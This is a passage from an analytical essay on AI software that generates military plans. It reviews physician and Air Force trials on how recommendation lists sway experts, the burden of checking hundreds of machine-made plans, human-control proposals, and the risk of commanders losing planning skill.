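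However, even forecasters with nothing in common would score high on this measure. The error on each question is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Every model faces the same outcomes, and that alone pushes their errors together. Imagine two random-number generators that each pick a number between 0 and 1, on questions where half the events happen. The expected correlation between their errors is:

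> Variance of the outcomes ÷ (variance of the outcomes + variance of the forecasts) = 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75

The reported correlations are therefore weak evidence that the models share blind spots. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement the researcher treats as normal. For example, two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more than a simple chance calculation predicts, even if neither depends on the other.

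A second model will also repeat any error in the map or intelligence report it shares with the first. A more direct safeguard would be to list the assumptions behind each plan and require at least one plan that still works if a shared assumption fails.

### Plans that aren't on the list

The best evidence on how a list affects experts comes from medicine. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested 228 American critical care physicians on difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each case, the physicians chose a treatment for the next four hours from 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure.

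The researchers randomly assigned each physician to receive from the AI either a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician also handled one case without AI. Five specialists had rated every treatment beforehand, and the researchers counted treatments with the top rating as optimal. The AI did well on sepsis patients in general but poorly on the cases in the study.

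| What physicians saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The single recommendation had the best results, but it significantly outperformed only the options to avoid. Its lead over the options to consider (p = 0.14) and over no AI (p = 0.077) wasn't statistically significant.

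The options to consider strongly influenced physicians' choices. Physicians who saw them chose one of the listed treatments 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% for physicians without AI. The effect didn't differ significantly between good and poor advice. A single recommendation raised the share choosing the named treatment from 8.0% to 26.8%, a slightly smaller percentage-point increase.

Physicians who saw a single poor recommendation often improved on it. They tended to choose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same amount of fluid with one drug instead of none, and these neighbouring treatments were optimal far more often than more distant ones. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that one simple, questionable suggestion prompted physicians to re-examine the patient's details, while several options took up their attention. Participants' comments fit this explanation, but only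 a few people made them. One found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

These results are evidence against the Air Force finding that several plans work better than one. The sepsis trial was much larger, and its participants were experts working on problems from their own field. But its AI listed the treatments with the lowest predicted risk of death, without choosing them for variety. A physician can also easily adjust a treatment by one step, while a commander who switches an attack from a bridge to boats has to start planning again.

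Every physician could also see the full list of treatments, whatever the AI suggested. A commander given three plans has no full list to compare them with, so a missing plan is probably harder to notice, as it was for the five Weasel users who repeated the omission in Weasel's list.

The physicians in the trial took the single recommendation about a quarter of the time. That is also a reason to doubt the claim in Brittain-Hale and Soldaat's article that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60 to 80% of the time, even wrong ones. Acceptance varies too much between tasks for one range to cover them all.

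The number of options can steer people too. *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, a randomised trial with 402 primary care physicians, found that 62% switched from the current treatment to an alternative when shown two or more alternatives, compared with 44% when shown one. All the alternatives were appropriate, so the extra switching may well have been good for patients. But the same effect could lead a commander to abandon a sound plan of their own if the software's alternatives are worse.

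The commander would probably benefit more from being able to ask the software to search for something specific, such as the best attack from the south, than from a longer list.

### Comparing plans across many futures

Plotting every plan on the same criteria and letting the commander judge can reduce the effect of a ranking. The chart in the Air Force experiments did this, and so does the robot-route display, though its designers tested it only by asking people for their opinions. Such charts usually show a single estimate for each criterion, without showing how much the result could vary.

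Jill Drury, Mark Pfaff, Gary Klein and colleagues developed a method that shows this variation. They call its aim "option awareness", an understanding of how the available options compare, as distinct from an understanding of the situation itself. For a river crossing, it could work like this:

1. The software lists the options.
2. It simulates each one many times, varying what nobody knows, such as the enemy's strength or the state of the roads.
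3. It plots the whole range of results for each option on a common scale.

With invented figures, the comparison might come out as follows:

| Plan | Casualties in the middle case | Casualties in the worst tenth of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Over the bridge at dawn | 30 | 120 or more |
| By boat at night | 45 | 60 or more |

A ranking by the middle case would put the bridge first. Someone who sees the whole range might prefer the boats because they are more robust, meaning they do acceptably well in most futures. *Operationalizing C2 Agility*, a paper by the developers, says that the display lets people compare options by eye instead of imagining how each would turn out. It reports that the developers' earlier experiments found improvements in accuracy, speed and confidence. Medical Xpress' *Emergency response could be faster, better, and more confident* (2013) summarises a later paper by the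 group that reached similar conclusions.

The developers have also tried the method in more realistic conditions. *Sympathetic Decisions* (Drury, Klein and colleagues, 2013) describes a week-long simulation in which emergency responders played their real-life roles and used two displays of this kind. One display had to account for how a decision would affect others, which matters to a brigade that shares roads and helicopters with its neighbours.

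The method's inventors ran these tests themselves, and they did so in emergency response, where planners face hazards such as fires and floods, not an enemy trying to deceive them. The display also depends on which futures someone chose to simulate. If no simulated enemy blows up the bridge, the range of results for the dawn attack will look narrower and more reassuring than it should.

### Evidence without a recommendation

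In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, proposed going further. Most systems recommend one option and then explain why it is right. Under Miller's alternative, "evaluative AI", the software may filter out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it doesn't have to recommend any. The user decides which options to examine, and the software gives evidence for and against each.

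Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that measures how strongly each fact supports a hypothesis:

> Weight of evidence = log (probability of seeing the fact if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false)

Suppose inspectors find fresh cracks in 20% of bridges that hold under tanks and 60% of bridges that fail. For the hypothesis that a bridge will hold, the weight of finding fresh cracks is the natural logarithm of 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or about −1.1, so the cracks count against the hypothesis. A positive weight would count in its favour, and a weight of 0 would make no difference.

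Le and colleagues asked 302 online volunteers to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about six of them. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against each of the three prices.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed with the AI when it was right |
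|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction only | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% |

Hiding the prediction led people to agree with wrong answers less often, but also to miss many right ones. Showing the evidence for every price recovered most of that loss. The third group also gave the most accurate estimates overall and took no longer.

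Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with the first group, the third agreed with wrong predictions 20.6 percentage points less often and rejected right ones 6.6 points more often. Even if everyone who rejected a wrong prediction then chose the correct price, the third group's display would lead to more correct answers only when the AI was right less than about 76% of the time. This threshold assumes people would respond the same way to a more accurate AI, which they might not.

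The evidence could also mislead. For one house, it pointed strongly to a medium price, and every participant chose medium. The price was high.

Kornowicz (2024) independently tested evaluative AI in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* and found no benefit. In the 2024 study, 375 people in Germany estimated the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Lower scores were better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. People using evaluative AI scored 0.230, those with no help scored 0.200, and those who saw only the AI's recommendation scored 0.173. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the scores were noisy because each person made only four judgements.

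Kornowicz's participants had to click a button to see the evidence, and only 57 of the 91 in the evaluative AI group opened it in every round. This can't fully explain why the group didn't do significantly better, because people who saw the evidence automatically didn't either. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation, and a tired staff officer probably would.

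Both experiments tested members of the public on questions with a right answer. Evidence about a plan of attack would be harder to produce, and if it came from the model that wrote the plan, it would share the model's blind spots.

### The commander's plan first

A commander who sketches a plan before seeing the software's list can compare the two. Weasel's small test found no sign that sketching first protects people from a computer's omissions, and the medical evidence is mixed.

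*Who Goes First?* (2022) compared showing 19 veterinary radiologists the AI's advice before and after they gave an initial answer, and found that both orders took about the same time. Le and colleagues, citing this study and another, say that experts who commit to an answer first are less likely to use the AI's advice, even when the AI is more accurate. Mastrianni and colleagues likewise report that delaying the advice can make people less likely to accept it, whether it is right or wrong. They also describe an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when the AI's advice came first.

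Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders on 70 clinicians making diagnoses, with an AI giving its opinion either before or after the clinician. The AI then compared the two opinions and commented on the differences. Accuracy was 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician did, compared with 75% for clinicians using ordinary resources, so the order mattered much less than having a second opinion.

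The trial also exposed a problem with asking the human first, because the AI then copied the clinician's diagnoses despite being told to reason independently. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, the researchers later checked 58 cases. The AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it went second, compared with 3% when it went first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), which tested eight models, also treats a clinician's reasoning as something that can improve or worsen the AI's later advice.

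Planning software could also return three versions of the commander's own idea. The designer can prevent this by having the software generate its plans before it receives the commander's sketch.

### Changing the plans

Commanders already combine parts of their staff's plans, and software can support this by letting people edit its plans and scoring the result.

Shaikh and colleagues' route planner lets the user draw a route on the map, then scores it for speed, stealth and safety beside the best and worst of its own routes. The user can therefore consider routes outside the program's list and still compare them with the program's. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explores a related approach, in which the AI builds on the user's own reasons for a decision instead of starting with a recommendation.

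The sepsis trial gives some support for this way of working, since physicians did well by adjusting a weak suggestion. But a plan made of good parts can still fail, for example if the night crossing and the dawn attack both need the same engineers at four in the morning. The software or the staff has to test the combined plan again from the start.

NATO's Science and Technology Organization released a study in January 2026 on how people keep control of military AI, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. The study identifies 17 possible methods, including design guidelines. Nordic Defence Sector reports that it treats control as a matter for the whole system of people and technology, throughout the system's life. On that view, a commander's control over a list of plans depends partly on choices other people made long before the list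 appeared, such as where to set the minimum quality for a plan and which differences between plans to count.

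## Who checks the plans when a machine produces hundreds?

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials in which software helped officers plan air operations. The software was much faster than people, and in one trial some tools produced hundreds of answers to each problem. Someone still has to check which answers would work, and the Air Force has published very little about how anyone did this.

The Air Force calls the trials DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. They took place in Las Vegas and were led by the team behind the Advanced Battle Management System, which is meant to connect Air and Space Force operations. The users were mainly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. The first trial dealt with the preliminary step of working out which actions against a target are possible and permissible. The other two tested software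 that generated options.

### Ten plans in eight seconds

In DASH-2, held in the summer of 2025, six companies and one military team had two weeks to build tools that chose the best available weapon for a target. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley, of Air Force public affairs, reports that the tools answered in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human teams. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The software was about as accurate as people.

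Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that led the trial, told reporters that AI tools generated ten COAs in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to generate three (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). That makes the AI tools about 400 times faster per plan.

The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. At Claude's rate, a human team would write about 11 plans an hour, and 30 times that is about 340, far short of 6,000. Perhaps the "30 times" is an average across all the tools, or a comparison with a different group of people. A "solution" in this trial may also have been little more than a choice of weapon and aircraft, so a division staff shouldn't expect software to write 6,000 plans for ground attacks in an hour.

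Claude also said that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a tool that picks a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. An officer could easily miss that error, because the weapon, the aircraft and the target all look right on the screen. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks, and expected later versions to include such factors.

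His remarks don't necessarily contradict the claim that the software was as accurate as people, since the human plans may have contained mistakes just as often. But even at the same error rate, hundreds of plans take far more checking than a few. If 30% of plans are bad, three human plans will include about one bad plan, and 300 machine plans will include about 90.

Henley mentions one case in which a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. (A plan is valid if experts judge it workable and tactically sound.) So one fault must have accounted for more than two thirds of the invalid recommendations. The developers had only one thing to fix, but a user who doesn't know about the fault may be given a list with dozens of plans affected by it.

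### Ninety-seven per cent against forty-eight

DASH-3 began in September 2025, with American, Canadian and British operators. The tools now had to generate whole COAs for problems ranging from an air strike to protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026) reports that the software needed less than a minute, and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans met that standard.

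This compares the best of several tools with people in general. Seven teams built software for the trial, and the Air Force has published a validity figure for only one team's tool. An army that bought one of the other six might get much worse plans.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, added several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately put people under pressure and gave them one hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One participant, an airman with two years' training, had no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and people forgot much of the material when they had to decide. The company with the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software beforehand, and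 the one-minute planning time presumably excludes that work.

The 48% figure is therefore a poor guide to how an experienced staff performs on familiar work. But junior officers in a real war will also face unfamiliar problems in a hurry, and software that stores every page of the briefing would help them.

The trial was a weak test of the mistake Claude had described, because its simulation couldn't fully represent weather. People introduced the effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund said weather wasn't a primary focus, but the laboratory's commander described it as a key one in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*. Either way, a 97% score under these conditions doesn't show that the tools had learned to keep infrared weapons out of cloud.

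The Air Force's research laboratory took part in the trials, and its 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on performance, workload and teamwork in DASH-2. But the Air Force doesn't appear to have published a technical report. Its releases omit who the evaluators were, how many plans they judged, what standard they applied and whether they knew which plans came from a machine.

If 48% meant 12 valid plans out of 25, the true rate could plausibly be between 28% and 69%. The best tool's lead is large enough that it would probably hold up despite that uncertainty, but it might not hold up if the judging was biased. An evaluator who knows that a tidy, complete-looking plan came from the new software may forgive its faults or look harder for them.

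### The trials in 2026

The Air Force held a larger trial in May 2026 that combined three kinds of tool. The first recommended actions against a target, the second ranked the weapons for each action, and the third added the supporting forces to make a COA. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that the operators also acted as expert evaluators, testing the software's logic and giving feedback to developers sitting behind them. This is a good way to improve the tools, but operators who have spent two weeks helping to build them aren't ideal judges of them.

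The release includes no validity figures. It quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now finish five or six with the software, though the team had also had a week's practice by then. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was continuing (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, July 2026).

Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a further DASH trial in July, in which software from the research laboratory measured runs with and without the companies' tools and showed the results immediately. Ohlund said the trials were moving towards ambiguous problems in which people must weigh trade-offs and no answer is perfect. Such problems are much closer to a commander's choice among COAs than matching a missile to a target is. They also make validity a less useful measure, because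 two plans can both be valid while only one takes a risk the commander would accept. This release also gives no figures for speed or quality.

### Three hundred plans for one problem

Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. If 70% of those are valid, 210 would work and 90 wouldn't.

If an officer needs two minutes to check each plan, checking the 300 plans for one problem would take ten hours. Checking all 6,000 plans, which the software produced in an hour, would take 200 hours, or a full eight-hour shift for 25 people.

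Checking even ten plans can use up most of the time the software saves. Assuming Claude's figures and two minutes per check, a staff that writes three plans by hand spends 16 minutes writing and six checking, or 22 in total. With the software, the staff waits eight seconds and spends 20 minutes checking ten plans. That saves about two minutes, or nothing if people normally check their plans as they write them, though the staff has ten plans to choose from instead of three.

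Checkers also make mistakes. The next table assumes that they reject 80% of unsound plans and approve 95% of sound ones.

| Valid plans | Unsound plans out of 300 | Unsound plans approved | Share of approved plans that are unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90 | 18 | 8% |
| 90% | 30 | 6 | 2% |
| 97% | 9 | about 2 | under 1% |

Raising the share of good plans from 70% to 97% cuts the number of bad plans by a factor of ten, from 90 to nine. The table slightly overstates the benefit, though. Developers fix obvious mistakes first, so the remaining nine bad plans may be harder to spot than the original 90, and people tend to check less carefully when a machine is nearly always right.

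A staff doesn't have to check every plan. If the bad plans are spread evenly through the list, an officer who starts at the top will find three good ones after checking four or five on average, which takes less than ten minutes. But the officer never looks at the other 295, so the order of the list matters a lot.

The highest-ranked plans can be worse than the rest. If the software ignores cloud cover, for example, it will overrate every plan that relies on an infrared weapon and move those plans up the ranking. About three of the top ten plans would be unsound if the 90 unsound plans were spread evenly through the list, but with this error all ten could be.

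Shared errors reduce the work of checking once someone has noticed them. If 60 of 90 bad plans fail for the same reason, an officer who finds that reason in one plan can have the software remove or correct all 60. Checkers should record why a plan failed instead of just deleting it.

#### Volume without variety

All 300 plans could be near-copies. Combining ten similar jets, six similar bombs and five takeoff times gives 300 versions of one strike. The Air Force reported how many solutions the tools produced but not how much the solutions differed. The three plans that people wrote in 16 minutes may well have contained more ideas than the machine's ten plans.

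Ohlund argues reasonably for generating many plans anyway. A bomber can approach a target from several directions, each with its own risks and its own need for refuelling, jamming and other support. Software can explore all of these and keep the unused plans in case the situation changes. If an airfield closes, for example, the software could immediately find a plan that doesn't use it. The staff don't have to spend time on a stored plan until it is needed, but an officer may then see it for the first time during an emergency, with almost no time to check it.

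#### The filter's share of the decision

Software can cut 300 plans to three by grouping similar ones and discarding those below a minimum quality. The commander sees only those three, so whoever set the filter's rules, perhaps a programmer who has never met the commander, has in effect rejected the other 297.

Ohlund distinguishes a human "in the loop", who helps prepare the decision, from a human "on the loop", who makes some final decisions while the computer does the "triaging, prioritizing and sequencing". The laboratory's commander told SIGNAL Media that the human will always be the final decision-maker. That can be true even when software has made nearly all the choices leading up to the decision.

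Joining several tools, as in the May 2026 trial, adds more filters. The last tool builds COAs from the weapons that the second tool ranked, so it can't use any that the second tool left out. Errors can also accumulate. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time.

A staff can test a filter by reading some of the plans it rejected. If the commander would have wanted to see one in ten of the rejected plans, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. It is better to do this during an exercise than a battle, and the commander should read the sample personally because the filter substitutes for the commander's judgement.

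### When there is no time to compare

Sometimes it is better to act on a single quick answer. Suppose the software's first plan has a 60% chance of success if the commander acts at once, and comparing three plans would raise that to 75%, but each minute of delay lowers the chance by five percentage points. Comparing is then worthwhile only if it takes less than three minutes. A crew with 90 seconds before a missile arrives should act on the first sound plan, while a staff planning tomorrow night's strike can spend another half hour comparing plans without hurting its chances.

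Three US House members have accepted part of this argument. In July 2026 they introduced a bill to keep people in charge of lethal decisions, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The bill would also require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. It exempts missile defence. A commentary in Small Wars Journal (2026) infers from this exemption that the real question is which missions need a person's approval at the time and which a commander can authorise in advance, within limits.

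Advance authorisation fits well with showing several plans, because the commander can compare ways of responding to a missile attack weeks before one happens. Advance authorisation is still risky, as the Patriot accidents of 2003 showed.

The enemy sets some deadlines, as when a missile is in flight or a mobile launcher is about to drive away. But a headquarters that attacks a list of fixed buildings largely chooses its own pace, and software that produces targets faster makes a faster pace look normal.

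#### How fast is planning now?

Companies that sell planning software have an incentive to advertise large time savings. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page on a defence news site, claims that the company's AI agents cut planning time by 36%. It cites results from Thunderforge, a Pentagon project at the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. No published government measurement appears to confirm the figure.

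A 36% time saving is at least more believable for a whole planning process than a 400-fold speed-up. Generating COAs is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing an executable plan. If all 13 steps took equally long, making that one instantaneous would save less than 8% of the total time.

The best government source concerns targeting, which is related to planning but narrower. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, testified to a House subcommittee in May 2026 about Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. In his *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) credits the Maven Smart System and a data platform with helping US forces strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" within weeks. He also says these tools shortened targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and cut the time to synchronise targeting in the Middle East from weeks to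 hours.

Stanley was also making the case for extending these tools to more than three million users. His statement includes no error rate and no explanation of how the times were measured. A reduction from days to seconds could mean that software removed a lot of waiting and copying between systems, but it could also mean that people spent less time checking.

#### The September 2026 hearing

Critics raised the second possibility on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. The five witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. They came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University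 of Massachusetts Boston, according to the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (June 2026), a briefing for United Nations talks, argues that the speed and scale of these systems should stay within what their users can mentally handle, because otherwise decisions are automated in practice, even if a person approves each one. Branka Marijan similarly warns in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that shorter targeting cycles could make human judgement "procedural rather than reflective".

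Public figures aren't enough to tell whether this has already happened. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn statement by the Pentagon's AI chief that describes 2,000 targets within 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. But many teams work at the same time, and some may have studied their targets for days beforehand, so an individual target could have received anywhere from three minutes to three weeks of attention. Outsiders could tell only if the Pentagon published the review times and how often reviewers rejected a target.

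Just Security treats the pace of operations and overreliance on AI as separate risks, which seems right. An officer who trusts the machine too much won't use extra time to check its plans, and training against automation bias won't help if there are only ten seconds to review each one.

Some proposals would limit planning software as well as weapons. In June 2026, members of the House Armed Services Committee backed a defence bill that would extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked Congress to guarantee operators "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment" before they approve a target.

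A headquarters could calculate how many plans its staff has time to check. If a decision is due in 30 minutes, the staff needs ten minutes to issue orders, and a proper check takes five minutes per plan, they can check four plans. The software should then show no more than four, even if it has generated hundreds.

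## Does choosing among machine-made plans keep human expertise in use?

Choosing among four machine-made plans gives a commander regular practice at judging whether a plan would succeed and whether the result would be worth the losses. It gives almost no practice at inventing a plan, such as thinking of a night crossing by boat when nobody has suggested one. The commander will need that skill if the network fails or every plan on the list is bad.

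### The deskilling argument

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice after a machine takes over the work. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) applies the idea to moral skills, such as knowing when force is justified and how much to use. Following Aristotle, she argues that people acquire these skills only through repeated practice, at first guided by someone who already has them. If machines make the decisions, soldiers lose that practice even if the machines decide well.

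Vallor argues that keeping a human supervisor doesn't solve the problem. Approving or vetoing a decision takes a much narrower set of skills than making it, especially when the supervisor has a fraction of a second or oversees dozens of machines. A supervisor also has to know enough to overrule the machine. Vallor says this expertise comes from making the same kind of decision many times, with feedback from people already good at it. Later supervisors won't have the experience that the first ones gained before the system arrived.

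Vallor was writing about autonomous weapons and cyber defence, whereas planning software usually leaves people with more time and more to decide. French and Lindsay extend her argument to military decision-making in general and say that much of it applies to practical skills too. They worry that soldiers could end up in an "observer-caretaker role", watching the software make decisions and keeping it running. Someone who has gone years without weighing the harms and benefits of an attack may not notice when the software starts to propose illegal attacks.

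French and Lindsay compare this to navigation by the stars, which the US Naval Academy stopped requiring in the age of GPS and later required again. The fleet wanted a backup, and it wanted sailors who could tell when their GPS was wrong. The second reason applies even to planning software that never breaks down, because an officer who can still plan by hand can more easily spot a bad machine-made plan.

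An option generator would keep some of a commander's expertise in use. A commander who compares a fast plan with a slower one that endangers fewer civilians has to weigh speed against lives. The list may also include an option the commander had missed, but choosing from it gives no practice at finding such options alone.

In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, Vallor (2014) calls deskilling an empirical question and notes that computers freed many office workers from filing and copying to do more demanding work. She says that technology can also build moral skills. No published study seems to have measured how well officers plan by hand after months of choosing from machine-made plans.

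The best-known recent measurement of skill after AI use comes from medicine, so it is only an analogy for military planning. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so other changes could explain some or all of the fall.

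These doctors made the final decision throughout, so if AI did cause the fall, keeping that authority was not enough to protect their skill. However, planning an attack takes much more than the attention needed to spot a growth on a screen. The study is a good reason to measure officers' planning skill, but not a basis for predicting how much of it they would lose.

### How experts find a plan

The psychologist Gary Klein developed a different account of expertise from studies of fire commanders in the 1980s. He calls it recognition-primed decision-making, and it goes roughly like this:

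1. The expert recognises the situation as a familiar kind.
2. A plausible action comes to mind.
3. The expert imagines carrying it out and looks for problems.
4. If it would work, the expert does it. If it has a flaw, the expert fixes it or moves on to the next idea.

An experienced brigade commander might look at the river town, remember a similar crossing and immediately think of sending boats downstream. The commander then imagines the crossing, realises that the boats would arrive after sunrise, and moves the start two hours earlier. The commander never compares the boats with the bridge. Researchers call this satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one.

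Klein and his colleagues found that the first idea skilled chess players have is often a good one. Later research found that when skilled people dropped their first idea for another, the replacement was usually worse. The chess finding may not apply to commanders, though, because they can't see the whole battlefield the way a player sees the whole board.

*A Recognitional Planning Model* (Schmitt and Klein, 1999) turned this account into a planning method for headquarters. The commander comes up with a rough plan while still working out what the mission requires, often with a few trusted advisers. The staff works out the details and looks for flaws, then wargames this one plan against several enemy plans. If it holds up, the headquarters adopts it without a separate stage for comparing alternatives. The staff can still propose an alternative at any time, but it has to compete with a plan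 that people have been improving all along.

They object that the standard process makes the commander, usually the most experienced person present, choose from other people's ideas. They cite an earlier study of a Marine regiment in which the commander produced better options than the staff in a fraction of the time. Both of them took part in that study. They were writing about human staffs, but the objection applies equally to a commander choosing from a machine's list. They also point out that two of a staff's three plans are often fillers.

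Schmitt and Klein also observed that planning teaches people about the problem. When a planning section handed its plans to the people who had to carry them out, much of this understanding was lost, and the recipients often ignored the plans because they didn't know the reasoning behind them. With machine-made plans, the whole staff is in the recipients' position. It may choose a good plan and still struggle to change it when the enemy does something unexpected.

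#### Trials of the one-plan methods

The US Army tried Schmitt and Klein's method for two weeks at Fort Leavenworth in 2003, with a brigade staff assembled for the purpose. Participants estimated that it took at least 30% less time than the standard process, but no second staff planned the same missions for comparison. Participants also felt they tended to rush through mission analysis. They mostly wanted tools to help them picture the battlefield, and none asked for a tool to generate or evaluate courses of action.

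Peter Thunholm, a Swedish army officer and psychologist, built a similar method for Sweden. In *Ett steg mot en föreskrivande modell för militärt taktiskt beslutsfattande* ("a step towards a prescriptive model for military tactical decision-making"), Thunholm (2000) criticises the Swedish army's 21-step process, which required officers to describe three of their own plans in some detail, through to the end of the battle. He thought this took too much time away from understanding the situation, and that no such description could capture a fight in which each side keeps reacting to the other.

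Thunholm's method, Planning Under Time-pressure, starts with rough sketches of possible plans and develops only one in detail. *The Planning Under Time pressure model* (Thunholm, 2006) summarises two experiments that compared it with the old Swedish process. Officers using the new method decided significantly faster and were more confident in their decisions. Their decisions were about as good in the first experiment and better in the second. By 2006, it was the only tactical planning method that the Swedish National Defence College taught army and navy officers.

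Nine in ten participants committed to a plan before the method called for a decision. If experienced officers settle on a plan that early, many will have a favourite before the software's list arrives, and may use the list only to confirm it.

In a third version, tested in Canada, planners develop one course of action at a time. *Development and Evaluation of an Intuitive Operations Planning Process* (Bruyn Martin, Bandali and colleagues, 2006) compared this process with the standard Canadian one. The new process was more efficient, produced better planning documents and involved a lower workload. But participants trusted it less and thought it more likely to lead to errors, including critical ones. Some were reluctant to commit to a single plan.

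Those fears may have been justified or come from unfamiliarity, since none of the participants had experience with the new process. The researchers also acknowledge a learning effect between the scenarios and say a balanced experiment would have needed more teams. In all three countries, people who designed the method helped test it. The trials are decent evidence that developing one plan saves time without an obvious loss of quality, at least in exercises.

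### Who needs a list?

If Klein is right, an expert facing a familiar problem gains little from a list of machine-made plans. The expert already has a workable plan and could spend the time improving it instead of reading three others. Novices recognise fewer situations, so a list gives them ideas they wouldn't have had. Weasel's results fit this pattern, since the tool significantly helped the less experienced users but not the five experts.

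An expert facing an unfamiliar problem is probably closer to a novice than usual. An armoured brigade commander running a relief operation after a flood may recognise very little, so seeing several different plans could help. Supporters of one-plan methods reasonably object that the quality of a plan depends mainly on whether people have understood the situation, and that a new situation doesn't in itself make comparing plans more useful. A set of evacuation plans would help more if each assumed a different reason why people are refusing to leave their homes.

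Performance and learning also conflict, because the officers whom a list helps most today are the ones who most need practice at making plans. A captain who gets a better result by choosing from the software's list may become a colonel who has few plans of their own to remember, and recognition depends on those memories.

#### The case for comparing

Defenders of the standard process reply that comparing plans protects commanders from fixating on a favourite, as many of the officers in the tank-army exercise seem to have done. A serious second plan gives the staff a reason to ask what conditions would make the first one fail.

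Thunholm accepts part of this argument. He cites the large body of laboratory research on bias and says he designed his method to allow for it. In the 2003 trial at Fort Leavenworth, the staff chose to run a "premortem" in every round of planning. In a premortem, people imagine that the plan has failed and explain why. This tests a plan without requiring a second one, but it depends on junior officers being willing to criticise the commander's idea.

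Schmitt and Klein never saw a wargame invalidate a plan, and took this to mean that bad plans fail earlier. It could equally mean that a staff that has spent hours on the commander's plan doesn't try very hard to break it, which would also support the defenders.

An officer's experience may also come mostly from exercises, where the opposing force tends to fight in a familiar way. A plan that feels right because of that experience could be wrong against a real enemy, and predictable too. However, the limited evidence on predictability favours one-plan methods. Swedish division-level groups using Thunholm's one-plan method produced somewhat bolder plans than groups using the standard method, whose plans stuck more closely to doctrine.

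### Officers supply the idea, software the detail

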